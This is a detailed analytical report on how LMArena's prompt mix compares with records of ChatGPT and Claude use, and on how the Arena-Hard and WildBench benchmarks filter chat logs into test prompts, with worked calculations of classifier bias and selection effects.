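Over time LMArena replaced the model that assigns the labels, moving from a version of Llama 3 to DeepSeek V3. It tested both against labels agreed by at least two of four stronger models. Precision is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. They determine how common a category appears to be:

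labelled share = true share × recall / precision

The old model found 89% of the instruction-following prompts (recall), but only 57% of the prompts it labelled as instruction following belonged in the category (precision). The new model had a recall of 70% and a precision of 89%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the measured share to the true share, which is 0.886/0.566 = 1.57 for the old model and 0.698/0.886 = 0.79 for the new one. Switching models therefore roughly halves the category's measured size on the same prompts. LMArena attributed most of the drop to the new classifier.

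The same formula works for the other categories in the test:

| Category | Old precision and recall | New precision and recall | Change in labelled share from the new classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 57%, 89% | 89%, 70% | −50% |
| Hard prompts | 77%, 49% | 79%, 60% | +20% |
| Maths | 80%, 90% | 83%, 90% | −4% |
| Creative writing | 84%, 82% | 88%, 86% | 0% |

The new classifier alone should therefore have raised the measured share of hard prompts by about a fifth, which LMArena didn't mention when it reported the increase. The classifier still misses 40% of the prompts that the stronger models labeled hard. If its error rates in the test apply to the whole site, the true share in mid-2025 was closer to half than to a third.

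The new classifier barely affects maths and creative writing, so their decline seems to be real. Caoui also found a fall in maths and writing, using separate labels. School holidays can't explain the fall in maths, since his 2025 data cover more of the school year than his 2024 data. The arrival of a broader public is a plausible cause, but nobody can test this without information about the voters.

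The reported rise in coding prompts is doubtful. LMArena identifies them with a fixed rule instead of a language model, and it applies the rule to the answers as well as the prompts. By Caoui's measurements, answers doubled in length between the two releases and had far more formatting, so they contained more text that could trigger the rule. Under Caoui's own labels, coding fell slightly. In October 2025 LMArena tightened the rule because it had been counting prompts that only resembled code, such as text with formatting marks. The category shrank after LMArena applied the new version to old votes as well.

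### Greetings, riddles and repeats

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that 2.1% of the prompts were greetings, such as "hi", in various languages. *Who Defines "Best"?* counted more than 1,000 such prompts in the 2025 release, a little under 1%.

Two replies to "hi" are usually much alike, yet visitors picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Across all prompts they did so in only 72.5%. *Who Defines "Best"?* suggests that the choices were arbitrary and add noise. They may also be honest reactions to tone, since some people like a cheerful greeting and others a short one. In both cases the effect is small. If A wins 60% of all other battles and greetings are coin flips that make up 2% of the total, A's overall win rate is

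0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 50% = 59.8%

Arena's limit on copies of common prompts reduces the effect further.

Riddles get more attention. The best known asks how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry". Many language models used to get this wrong because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. The question appears 205 times in the 2025 release, with small changes in wording, and accounts for 0.15% of the votes. Even if one of two otherwise equal models always answered it correctly and the other never did, the first model's win rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

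The timing of such prompts is a bigger problem than their number. Arena found that visitors submit them when a new model appears. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the share of new prompts dropped sharply and versions of the strawberry question were among the most common. New models also get extra battles, so their first scores may depend on riddles more than their later ones do. As a hypothetical example, if riddles made up 5% of a model's first votes and it won them all, but it was otherwise equal to its opponents, its win rate would be 52.5% instead of 50%. That difference is worth about 17 points, more than twice the gap between the top two models in November 2026. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models that it first tested anonymously as preliminary until they collect enough votes after release, partly because the community's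 prompts can change after a launch.

Puzzles as a whole are harder to count because no study reports their share separately. A topic combining puzzles and maths was among the three largest in mid-2024, but maths has since declined. The maths label also covers a mixture of prompts. Of 8,035 prompts that Arena had labelled as maths in the 2025 release, GPT-5.2 classified only 2,773 as clear problems with a checkable answer.

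Arena ran the freshness study to find out whether a developer could cheat by training a model on old prompts, not to measure what people want. It compared prompt embeddings and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Staff chose that threshold by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day, and less than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark. Such freshness is good protection against memorising, but it doesn't measure the mix of topics, since a site devoted to chess could have fresh prompts every day.

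When Arena compared each prompt with every earlier one, including those from the same day, the figure was 65%. Its article describes this once as the share of prompts seen before and once as the share that are unique, but only the second reading fits the other numbers. If 35% of prompts are repeats, and 60% of those are the same person asking again on the same day, then these same-day repeats are 0.35 × 0.60 = 21% of all prompts. Removing them leaves 79 of every 100 prompts, of which 65 are unique. That is 82%, close to the 80% that Arena reports.

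In about a fifth of battles, the visitor repeated a question they had already asked that day. Arena says people enter a prompt, vote, and then start a new battle with the same prompt to see how two other models do. It calls this encouraging, because the pairs of models differ and one person's votes on the same question should be consistent. But it also gives extra weight to the questions of people who test models this way. The limit on copies probably doesn't prevent this, since it applies to the most frequently repeated prompts on the site, and a riddle that only one person uses wouldn't be among them.

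Some of these repeats may come from people who disliked both answers and wanted another try. Arena doesn't separate them from the testers.

### Testing a model and getting something done

A prompt alone often doesn't reveal why someone typed it. Among the examples Li and colleagues published, one visitor asks for the billionth largest prime number, which doesn't exist because the primes never end, and another sets up a mock Turing test. Both prompts look like tests. Two other visitors, who ask for a timetable for catching a 6:30 flight and a script that lists the audio outputs on a Linux computer, probably needed the answers.

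The difference matters because visitors who set a test usually know the right answer and can check it at a glance, while those who need help often can't check and go by how clear and convincing the answer is. *Who Defines "Best"?* used two language models to mark the answers to the checkable maths problems and kept the 2,143 battles where the markers agreed. In 23% of those battles, only one answer was right, and visitors chose it 74% of the time. If everyone had been testing with a known answer, that number should have been close to 100%. Many of these voters apparently either didn't know the answer or cared more about something else.

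In 2026, Arena began turning some direct chats into battles, which gave it a way to compare the two situations. The people in these chats had not come to compare anonymous models, and Arena's help page said direct chat had no voting. Partway through a conversation, the site showed them answers from two randomly chosen models and asked which was better. They could skip the question, and Arena discards skipped battles, so this source contains no ties.

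Prompts from direct chats were longer, harder and more technical than those from battle mode, although the usual assumption is that enthusiasts test models in battle mode while everyone else makes everyday requests. On this evidence, testers aren't the main cause of the site's technical tilt. If Arena kept only requests from people with work to do, the share of coding prompts would probably go up.

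That conclusion has limits, because visitors choose between the two modes. Direct chat gives free access to expensive models, which is more attractive to a programmer or student who wants an everyday assistant than to someone with an occasional question. The option to skip may also affect which prompts get votes, since a person fixing a program has a reason to read both answers closely, while a person who wanted a birthday message may just move on. "Harder" also partly reflects Arena's criteria, which reward specific, real-world prompts, as requests from someone's job tend to be. Arena described only the direction of these differences and gave no percentages, so they could be large or slight.

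Prompts from direct chats also come with earlier replies from a model the visitor chose, and the two competitors have to continue from there. Arena already had evidence that earlier replies affect results. Since its redesign in May 2025, visitors have been able to vote and then ask two new models a follow-up question, with both models seeing the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same session, and one session reached 118 votes. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but much less so when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in first ones. A vote in the middle of a conversation therefore depends partly on how well a model continues another model's work. People who switch assistants need that skill, but it matters little to those who always use the same one.

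Of Arena's data, the converted chats come closest to showing what people prefer when they need the answer. The site decides which sessions become battles, which reduces one kind of self-selection, but visitors still choose to come to Arena, use direct chat and vote. Arena now has votes from both these users and people who came to compare models, covering the same models and months. That is enough to work out whether the two groups prefer different models, but Arena has not published the comparison.

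## How arena prompts compare with other records of chatbot use

Arena asks its visitors to judge models, which may affect who comes and what they type. In most other records of chatbot use, people only wanted an answer. Comparing Arena's prompts with these records helps show how unusual its mix is, although every record leaves some people out.

### Public logs

Researchers outside the AI companies rely heavily on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about a million conversations each.

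WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers keep their conversations. WildBench's tasks come from this log, which runs from April 2023 to May 2024 (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*). The log includes timestamps and IP addresses, which give users' approximate locations.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is less independent of the arena. LMSYS collected it in 2023 from its own websites, including Chatbot Arena, so any similarity between this dataset and arena prompts is partly due to their shared source.

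Liu, Xie and Jiang point out in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) that English dominates both collections and that people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. Someone with an embarrassing medical question, for example, has good reason to use a service that doesn't share chats. Public datasets also lean towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). If that's right, a comparison with WildChat alone would exaggerate how technical arena prompts are.

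### ChatGPT

OpenAI can study far more conversations than any public log contains. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled messages from the consumer product for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and had GPT-5 assign each message to one of 24 topics. They labelled messages rather than conversations because many people use one long chat for many different subjects. They also gave GPT-5 up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "make it shorter" is hard to classify without context. They checked the labels against human judgments on messages from WildChat.

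Practical guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT messages, writing 28.1% and information seeking 21.3%. Tutoring, part of practical guidance, accounted for a tenth of all messages. In more than half of the writing messages, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they supplied. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. By mid-2025, 73% of messages appeared unrelated to work, though GPT-5 classified them from their text without information about users' jobs.

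OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release called Signals. According to the method it published with the first version, OpenAI labelled 100,000 messages a month from adults on consumer plans. With a sample that size, the sampling error on a share of 4% is about a tenth of a percentage point, not counting the random noise that OpenAI adds for privacy. The larger uncertainty comes from who is left out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

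According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages by August 2026, but practical guidance, writing and information seeking were still the most common uses.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The non-English share in Arena's 2025 release is similar, at 47.5%, but it is a share of prompts rather than users. The mix of non-English languages could also be very different.

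### Claude

Anthropic's usage reports describe a more technical group of users. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. These figures cover the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

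Anthropic also matches conversations to the occupations in which people normally do that kind of work. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use by this measure, compared with 4% of jobs in the United States.

The mix of tasks in the Claude app has been changing quickly. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025, and that most of them involved coding. By February the figure had fallen to 19%. Anthropic's March 2026 report partly attributes this to coding moving out of the app and into the programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to Claude. The news site The Decoder put coding at 35% of use in the February data. Since August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks had lost 18% of their share in the app and gained 14% in the API, according to PPC Land, a marketing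 news site. Personal use of the app rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of newcomers who arrived around the time of a Super Bowl advertisement. Coding's share of use in a chat app can therefore fall even as people use AI more for coding.

### The records side by side

The arena column below uses Caoui's labels, because his categories are closest to OpenAI's.

| | Arena | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
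| People | Visitors writing in English | Consumer accounts, all languages | Chat app and Cowork users |
| Unit | Conversations | Messages | Conversations |
| Period | April–July 2025 | Year to mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Labels describe | Main topic | What the user wants | What Claude produced |
| Coding | 13.1% | 4.2% | About 17%, with other technical work |
| Writing | 14.1% | 28.1% | About 33%, all written documents |
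| Seeking information | 40.5% | 21.3% | 17%, explanations |
| Practical guidance | 19.0% | 28.3% | 11%, guidance |

The Claude column is the hardest to compare with the others. If someone asks about a disease and gets a four-page report, OpenAI classifies the request as seeking information, but Anthropic may classify the report as a written document. The Claude data are also about a year newer.

### How much more coding does the arena have?

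Coding makes up 13.1% of English arena conversations and 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, about three times as much. Part of the gap could come from comparing conversations with messages, but probably not much. If coding conversations contain *L* times as many messages as other conversations, and coding makes up a share *c* of conversations, its share of messages is

*cL* / (*cL* + 1 − *c*)

With *c* at 13.1%, the result falls to 4.2% only if *L* is 0.29, which means coding conversations would have to be less than a third as long as the rest. They are more likely to be longer than average, because people who ask for code often come back with error messages. If so, counting conversations on both sides would widen the gap.

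The choice of population matters much more. OpenAI's own summary of the 2025 study called coding a "niche" activity, but the study covered only the consumer product. Suppose a tenth of all messages went to coding agents and every one of them concerned code. Overall, coding would make up

0.9 × 4.2% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.8%

which is almost exactly the arena's share. The one tenth is invented, but it shows how easily the answer can flip. The arena has too much coding if the target is ChatGPT's consumer users, and about the right amount if the target also includes a modest number of programmers working through agents.

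The definition of coding causes the most trouble when comparing the arena with Claude. Coding makes up 13.1% of arena prompts and about 17% of Claude's use (counted by technical outputs) under narrow definitions, and about 30% of each under broad ones. Reweighting arena votes to match Claude's users would thus multiply the coding votes by 1.3 under the narrow definitions and leave them unchanged under the broad ones. Mixing the definitions could make the weight too high, at 2.3 (30% over 13.1%), or too low, at 0.57 (17% over 30%).

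The mix of uses would look different again if measured in tokens. Among work conversations with Claude, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. If ten people ask for explanations and one builds an app, the app accounts for 9% of the conversations but about 60% of the tokens. Tokens are a sensible unit for a company tracking its spending, but a leaderboard that counts votes has no equivalent.

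In the earlier example, model A won 60% of coding prompts and 45% of the rest. Reducing the share of coding prompts from 13.1% to ChatGPT's 4.2% would lower A's score by about nine points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

### Questions of fact

In the table, information seeking makes up 40.5% of English arena conversations and 21.3% of ChatGPT messages. This gap of 19 percentage points is larger than the nine-point gap in coding, which critics of the arena mix usually complain about. Writing is half as common on the arena as on ChatGPT.

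The difference between ChatGPT and the arena in the balance of writing and information seeking could be largely due to counting messages in one and conversations in the other. A question of fact often takes one message, while a draft may go through many revisions. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. By mid-2025, writing and information seeking each made up about 24% of ChatGPT messages, while the arena had 2.9 information-seeking conversations for every writing conversation. The two services would have the same balance if writing conversations on ChatGPT were 2.9 times as long as information-seeking ones, which is a large difference but a conceivable one.

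People may also have less reason to bring their own writing to the arena. Someone who wants an email polished gains little from comparing anonymous models, and may not want to paste a private message into a site that publishes some of its data.

### Climate questions in a benchmark and in real chats

Liu and colleagues examined whether people using different chat services ask the same things about climate change, which overall shares don't show. They used a language model to find climate questions in the public logs, and kept 1,706 from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They added 3,033 questions that members of the French public asked ClimateQ&A, a chatbot specialising in climate. They compared these with ClimaQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks.

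Another language model labelled each question with up to three topics, three intentions and three expected forms of answer. The first label counted most, so with three labels the weights were 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

ClimaQA differed from real use in topic, intention and form of answer. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, which barely covered policy and the switch to clean energy, though people often asked about both. Looking up facts accounted for 60% of intentions in the benchmark and about 20% in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users also expected paragraphs and lists, while the benchmark mostly used short answers or multiple choice. When Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science, the differences in intention and form remained, so the difference in topic did not cause them.

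ClimaQA tests scientific knowledge with textbook questions, which have clear correct answers. A model could score well on it and still give poor advice about insulating a house.

Liu and colleagues compared topic shares across sets of real questions using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. The three sets of chatbot questions scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with one another, and questions from Reddit, a discussion site, scored at least 0.85 with each of them. This supports the assumption behind reweighting that prompts on a given subject are much alike wherever they come from.

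The support is only partial. Cosine similarity can be high even for very different kinds of text. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which were not written to answer chat prompts, scored 0.82 to 0.88. Users' intentions also varied more than their topics. Questions about causes and reasoning made up about 33% of ClimateQ&A and 37% of the Reddit questions, while users of the two general chatbots more often wanted something written. Reweighting by topic alone would not account for this difference.

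### How prompts change over time

Comparing records from different years also makes it hard to separate the effect of who the users are from the effect of when they wrote. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that writing fell from more than a third of ChatGPT messages to 24% between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Caoui found that writing also fell and information seeking also rose on the arena over almost the same period. Some of the arena's change may therefore reflect a general change in what people ask chatbots, and not only a change in who visits the arena.

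Existing users also account for part of the change at ChatGPT. Non-work messages grew eightfold in a year, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. Chatterji and colleagues traced more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages to changes among people who had already signed up. OpenAI later found that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

Seegmiller and Preum measured how prompts in WildChat differ by time, type of user and place, using the first message of each English conversation. Their main measure, MAUVE, converts texts into embeddings and scores the overlap between two collections from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, and those from groups of users who differed in when they joined or how much they typed scored 0.61. Prompts from different places,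 such as California, Paris and Tokyo, scored only 0.05.

In a sample of the prompts, later ones tended to be longer and to contain explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often submitted the same template repeatedly, which suggests another explanation for the very low score between places. A few heavy users could supply most of a city's prompts, and the score would then measure their habits more than those of people in Paris or Tokyo generally.

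Seegmiller and Preum then tested how drift affects models. They fine-tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and answers from one period, group or place, and tested them on prompts from a different one. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts.

The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. In the tests across time, the older model lost 44% and won 37%, with most of the rest tied. If a tie counts as half a win, the up-to-date model won about 54%, which equals a lead of roughly 26 points on Arena's scale. In the tests across user groups and across places, the mismatched model lost almost 90% and won no more than 2%.

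The amount of drift cannot explain that jump, because prompts differed less between groups of users than between periods. The design of the tests probably explains some of it. In the tests across time, the up-to-date model was also trained on the earlier months, so the two models shared much of their training data, whereas in the other tests their data came from separate sources. Repeated templates may also have helped the matched model. Seegmiller and Preum kept test prompts out of its training data, but variants of the same templates could have remained.

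The experiment doesn't show how a leaderboard's order would change, since it compares copies of one small model rather than rival chatbots. It is more directly relevant to judge benchmarks. A benchmark built on a fixed list of prompts from 2023 and 2024 gradually becomes less representative of current use as people ask for longer, more exact and more varied things.

### Which users the arena resembles

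Among groups with published figures, people who use the Claude app are closest to the arena in their share of coding. When coding is defined the same way, the two shares are within about four percentage points, even though the data come from different dates. The two differ more in their share of written documents, which make up about a third of what Claude produces. For an office that mainly wants reports and emails, the overall arena ranking gives writing too little weight.

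Prompts from ChatGPT's consumer users differ more from arena prompts. If everything outside the table's four topics is put in a fifth group, at least 28 of every 100 English arena prompts would have to move to another group to match ChatGPT's mix. Reweighting the five groups would correct this with a fairly small loss of precision. By the formula for effective sample size, 100,000 arena votes would then be about as precise as 74,000 unweighted ones. But reweighting would fix only the proportions, not the differences between prompts within a group. A riddle about history and a worried parent's late-night question might both count as seeking information.

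Reweighting Arena's prompts cannot make them represent some uses. Arena's text leaderboard filters out requests for pictures, so it cannot represent the 7.8% of ChatGPT messages that involve media. Votes on chat answers also cannot substitute for data on long sessions with a coding agent. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in the chat app. Even when the topic is the same, people delegate the job to the agent instead of steering a conversation as they do in the chat app.

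## How Arena-Hard and WildBench select prompts from chat logs

Arena-Hard and WildBench both start from real requests and keep very few of them. Arena-Hard keeps 500 of 200,000 arena prompts (one in 400), and WildBench keeps 1,024 tasks from about a million conversations (about one in a thousand). When a benchmark keeps so few, the selection rules can shape the mix as much as the users did. Both benchmarks date from 2024, and language models of that time did most of the sorting.

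### How Arena-Hard sorts prompts by topic

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the automated method behind Arena-Hard. LMSYS published an earlier account in an April 2024 blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*.

The first step removes duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and everything that isn't in English. According to the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from June 2024, this left 75,000 prompts. Language probably explains the smaller part of the loss. If 77% of the pool was in English, as with arena conversations up to January 2024, then about 154,000 prompts were, and more than half of those were duplicates or came from longer conversations. People often write back when the first answer wasn't good enough, so excluding longer conversations leaves out cases such as someone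 asking for a cover letter and then for a warmer version of it.

The next step sorted the remaining prompts by topic. An OpenAI model turned each prompt into an embedding, UMAP reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN grouped prompts that lay close together. This produced about 4,000 topics, or roughly 19 prompts per topic, and a language model named each one. HDBSCAN can leave an unusual prompt outside every group, and such a prompt could not reach the benchmark because the final draw was from the topics.

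The topic names describe the prompts only roughly. In the finished list on Hugging Face, a request for a Visual Basic function about processor use has the label "DDR4 RAM Specifications 32GB". The *arena_hard* documentation page for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, shows a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music, with the label "ABC Sequence Puzzles & Groups".

### The seven qualities

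GPT-4-Turbo then judged which of seven qualities each prompt had, and the prompt's score is the number of qualities it had. The same seven qualities define Arena's hard prompts. The instructions were to judge how well each prompt could "assess the capabilities of advanced AI assistants", so the score reflects how useful a prompt is as a test, not how typical it is of user requests.

The table applies the seven qualities to two real arena prompts from *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024), which used Llama 3 70B to label prompts by the same criteria. In one, someone is debugging a home email server because they can't get email to travel over a mobile connection while everything else uses their normal line. The other reads "How to pickup a girl?" The percentages are the shares of the 75,000 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled as having each quality.

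| Quality | What the prompt must do | Share of arena prompts | Email server | "How to pickup a girl?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Ask for a precise result | 57% | Yes | No |
| Domain knowledge | Require mastery of a subject | 63% | Yes | No |
| Complexity | Have several parts or variables | 35% | Yes | No |
| Problem-solving | Require a worked-out solution, not just facts | 35% | Yes | No |
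| Creativity | Require a creative approach | 26% | No | Yes |
| Technical accuracy | Require a correct and exact answer | 39% | Yes | No |
| Real-world application | Relate to practical use | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | **6** | **2** |

BenchBuilder discards every prompt that scores under six. The email server stays in, and the question about girls drops out.

A better-written question on the same subject would probably fail too. Suppose someone pastes in their last ten messages to a person they like, explains that the replies have become shorter, and asks for three flirty texts of under 20 words each. This request is specific, has several parts, calls for creativity and concerns real life. It arguably also involves problem-solving, so it meets five criteria. It cannot meet a sixth because it requires neither mastery of a subject nor technical accuracy.

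Any request that lacks two of the seven qualities is also excluded. Li and colleagues report that a question asking who was US president in 1975 scored four. Simple factual questions therefore drop out, although information seeking was the most common type of English request on the arena in both 2024 and 2025.

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 17.9% of the prompts a score of six or seven, but only 0.2% got all seven. Nearly every prompt that passes therefore lacks exactly one quality, which often seems to be creativity. In their post on hard prompts, Li and colleagues list four examples that scored six: the email server, a recipe for a nutrient solution for growing lettuce, an integral and a piece of graphics code. None has the creativity label. The only example with all seven qualities asks for a Python program whose lines rhyme when read aloud. Creative requests can pass, but it helps if they include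 a technical task.

To check GPT-4-Turbo's labels, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their majority label 85.6% of the time. If that rate applies to each quality separately and the errors are independent, a prompt that really has six qualities would score six or more only about 45% of the time. Whether a particular prompt gets in is therefore partly luck. Random errors wouldn't favour one topic over another, but a bias shared by all four models would, and comparing the models with one another cannot reveal it.

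### Dropping whole topics

BenchBuilder also discards every topic whose prompts have an average score under five. Greetings averaged 2.7, questions about American presidents averaged 3.2, and processing images with the OpenCV software averaged 5.5.

A topic's average score has to include the prompts that scored under six, since otherwise every topic would pass. A demanding request can therefore be excluded if most other prompts on its topic are simple. For example, writing an email to a difficult landlord might require legal knowledge, tact and planning, but if the algorithm grouped that request with requests to polish short emails, it would be excluded if the group's average was too low.

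Li and colleagues chart the scores of 48 topics. Restaurant recommendations scored lowest, followed by ideas for family weekends. "Flirty Texting Strategies" was fourth from the bottom, professional emails sixth and relationship advice twelfth. Python game development scored highest. They describe the low-scoring topics as "trivial or ambiguous questions", which is fair for greetings but not for work emails. Writing accounts for 28% of messages to ChatGPT, and many of the people who send those messages use a chatbot mainly to get well-judged emails.

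The published accounts of the limits differ somewhat. LMSYS wrote in April 2024 that the chosen topics averaged at least six. In the June version of the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo first removed prompts scoring under five and topics averaging under three, and GPT-4-Turbo then scored the rest. The limits of six for prompts and five for topics come from an October revision. These accounts may be compatible, because removing every prompt under six leaves only topics that average at least six. Still, anyone rebuilding the exact list would have to guess some of the steps.

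### Two prompts from each topic

More than 500 topics passed. Li and colleagues picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each, after checking for personal information and offensive content.

Taking the same number of prompts from each topic discards information about how often people ask about it. If 400 suitable prompts concern one topic and ten concern another, two are taken from each, so a prompt on the rarer topic is 40 times as likely to be selected. One chosen topic is Obsidian, a note-taking program. The topic's entries on Hugging Face include a request for a better prompt for tagging Obsidian documents and one for a guide to publishing Obsidian notes as a website. The topic makes up 0.4% of the benchmark, the same share as every other topic, however few people use the program.

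Equal sampling limits the number of prompts from each narrow topic, but not from programming as a whole. The chart lists Go web handlers, linked lists, Python data structures and PyTorch autoencoders as four separate topics, each of which could supply two prompts. The more finely the algorithm divides a subject, the more prompts that subject gets. Coding's share of the benchmark is roughly its share of the topics that passed, regardless of its share of the original requests.

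Coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard by WildBench's count, against 14% of English arena conversations in the summer of 2024 by Caoui's. From these shares one can work out how strongly the method favours coding:

(57% / 14%) / (43% / 86%) = 8.1

A coding prompt was thus about eight times as likely to be selected as any other prompt, or about three times as likely if the starting share is 30%, the broadest count of technical prompts. The true figure is uncertain because the dates and definitions don't match exactly, but the selection favored coding prompts at any plausible starting share.

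Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may not cover everything that matters, "potentially skewing towards prompts in technical domains". In the first version of their paper, they add that the models that labelled the prompts could have biased the selection. These caveats are rather mild, since LMSYS had already described the list in its blog post as mostly "technical problem-solving queries" and explained that the seven criteria required this.

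### Why Arena-Hard wants hard prompts

The seven qualities are meant to identify prompts that help tell models apart. Almost any chatbot can answer a greeting, so greetings reveal little about which model is better. Li and colleagues tested this by taking 50 prompts at each score from zero to seven and comparing three pairs of models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair had a stronger and a weaker model, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The stronger model won more often on higher-scoring prompts.

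This is a good reason to use hard prompts to find out which of two models is more capable. It also means that Arena-Hard exaggerates how much the choice of model matters to people with simpler requests. An office that uses a model to write emails may notice little difference after switching to one with a much higher Arena-Hard score.

The heavy share of coding prompts also makes Arena-Hard scores depend more on the choice of judge. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the candidate's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judge, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 41.5 to 56.1, while the score of GPT-4's June 2023 version fell from 37.9 to 30.6. Part of the change may be bias towards related models. LMSYS also found that Claude 3 Opus penalised small mistakes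 less, particularly in code and maths, where a small mistake can make the whole answer wrong. This difference would have affected scores less if fewer of the prompts had been coding or maths tasks.

### Version 2 and later use

Arena-Hard 2.0 came out in spring 2025, together with LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, a page for browsing the results. The benchmark has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 serve as judges.

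The new creative-writing list fills a gap, since a request for a story or a poem rarely has six of the seven qualities. But it doesn't make the benchmark representative, because creative writing would make up a third of the 750 prompts if they were pooled, compared with about 12% of arena prompts in mid-2025. People can report the creative-writing score separately, but readers must then decide how much weight to give each of the two rankings. Wizwand's *SOTA Creative Writing benchmarks and papers with code*, an automated index of results, lists 25 scores for the creative-writing part alone, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place.

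EvalScope's toolkit still offered the original 500 prompts in mid-2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, part of a database of test results, includes scores for 72 models on those prompts. The highest-scoring model is o1-mini, from September 2024.

People also confuse the two versions. The 98.6% correlation with human rankings is for the first version, but LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* attributes it to version 2. It also describes version 2 as 500 prompts from both Chatbot Arena and WildChat, but the WildChat prompts come from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat requests. About 4,500 prompts in 185 topics passed its filtering, and the team took two from each of the 125 highest-scoring topics to make Wild-Hard-Auto.

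### How WildBench filters WildChat

Lin and colleagues selected prompts from the same log as Wild-Hard-Auto but used less strict filters. The table lists the filters in the order the paper describes them.

| Filter | What drops out | Requests most likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Requests under 10 or over 3,000 tokens | Quick questions, very long documents |
| Turns | Conversations with more than five turns | Drafts that need many revisions |
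| Language | Everything except English | All requests from most non-English speakers |
| Toxicity | Toxic conversations | Probably some fiction and role play |
| Similarity | Requests too close to another one | Popular questions, templates |
| Device | All but the last conversation from each device | Regular tasks of heavy users |
| Difficulty | Tasks that three models all rate as easy | Routine help |
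| Human review | Nonsensical tasks | Unclear or careless requests |

Lin and colleagues filtered out similar requests by comparing embeddings and discarding those with a similarity score above 0.9, a limit they set by reading examples. To filter by difficulty, they had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus each assess the knowledge and reasoning a task needed, then rate it on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". They removed a task only if all three models gave it one of the two easiest ratings.

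Arena-Hard keeps a prompt only if one model judges that it has nearly every quality, whereas WildBench rejects a prompt as too easy only if every model rates it easy. The request for three flirty texts, which could not pass Arena-Hard's filter, could therefore pass WildBench's if a single model rated it as medium difficulty. "How to pickup a girl?" and AlpacaEval's question about the capital of Australia would still fail because they have fewer than ten tokens.

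One WildBench task is to write a poetic essay of over 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with many statistics and references to ancient Indian history. Arena-Hard would have excluded this prompt if GPT-4-Turbo had labeled it as requiring neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy.

Lin and colleagues randomly sampled 1,500 of the tasks that passed the difficulty filter, keeping the shares of task categories similar to those in the original data. GPT-4-Turbo then summarised what each user wanted. Human reviewers used these summaries to remove nonsensical tasks and also checked that the tasks were challenging and varied, which left 1,024 tasks.

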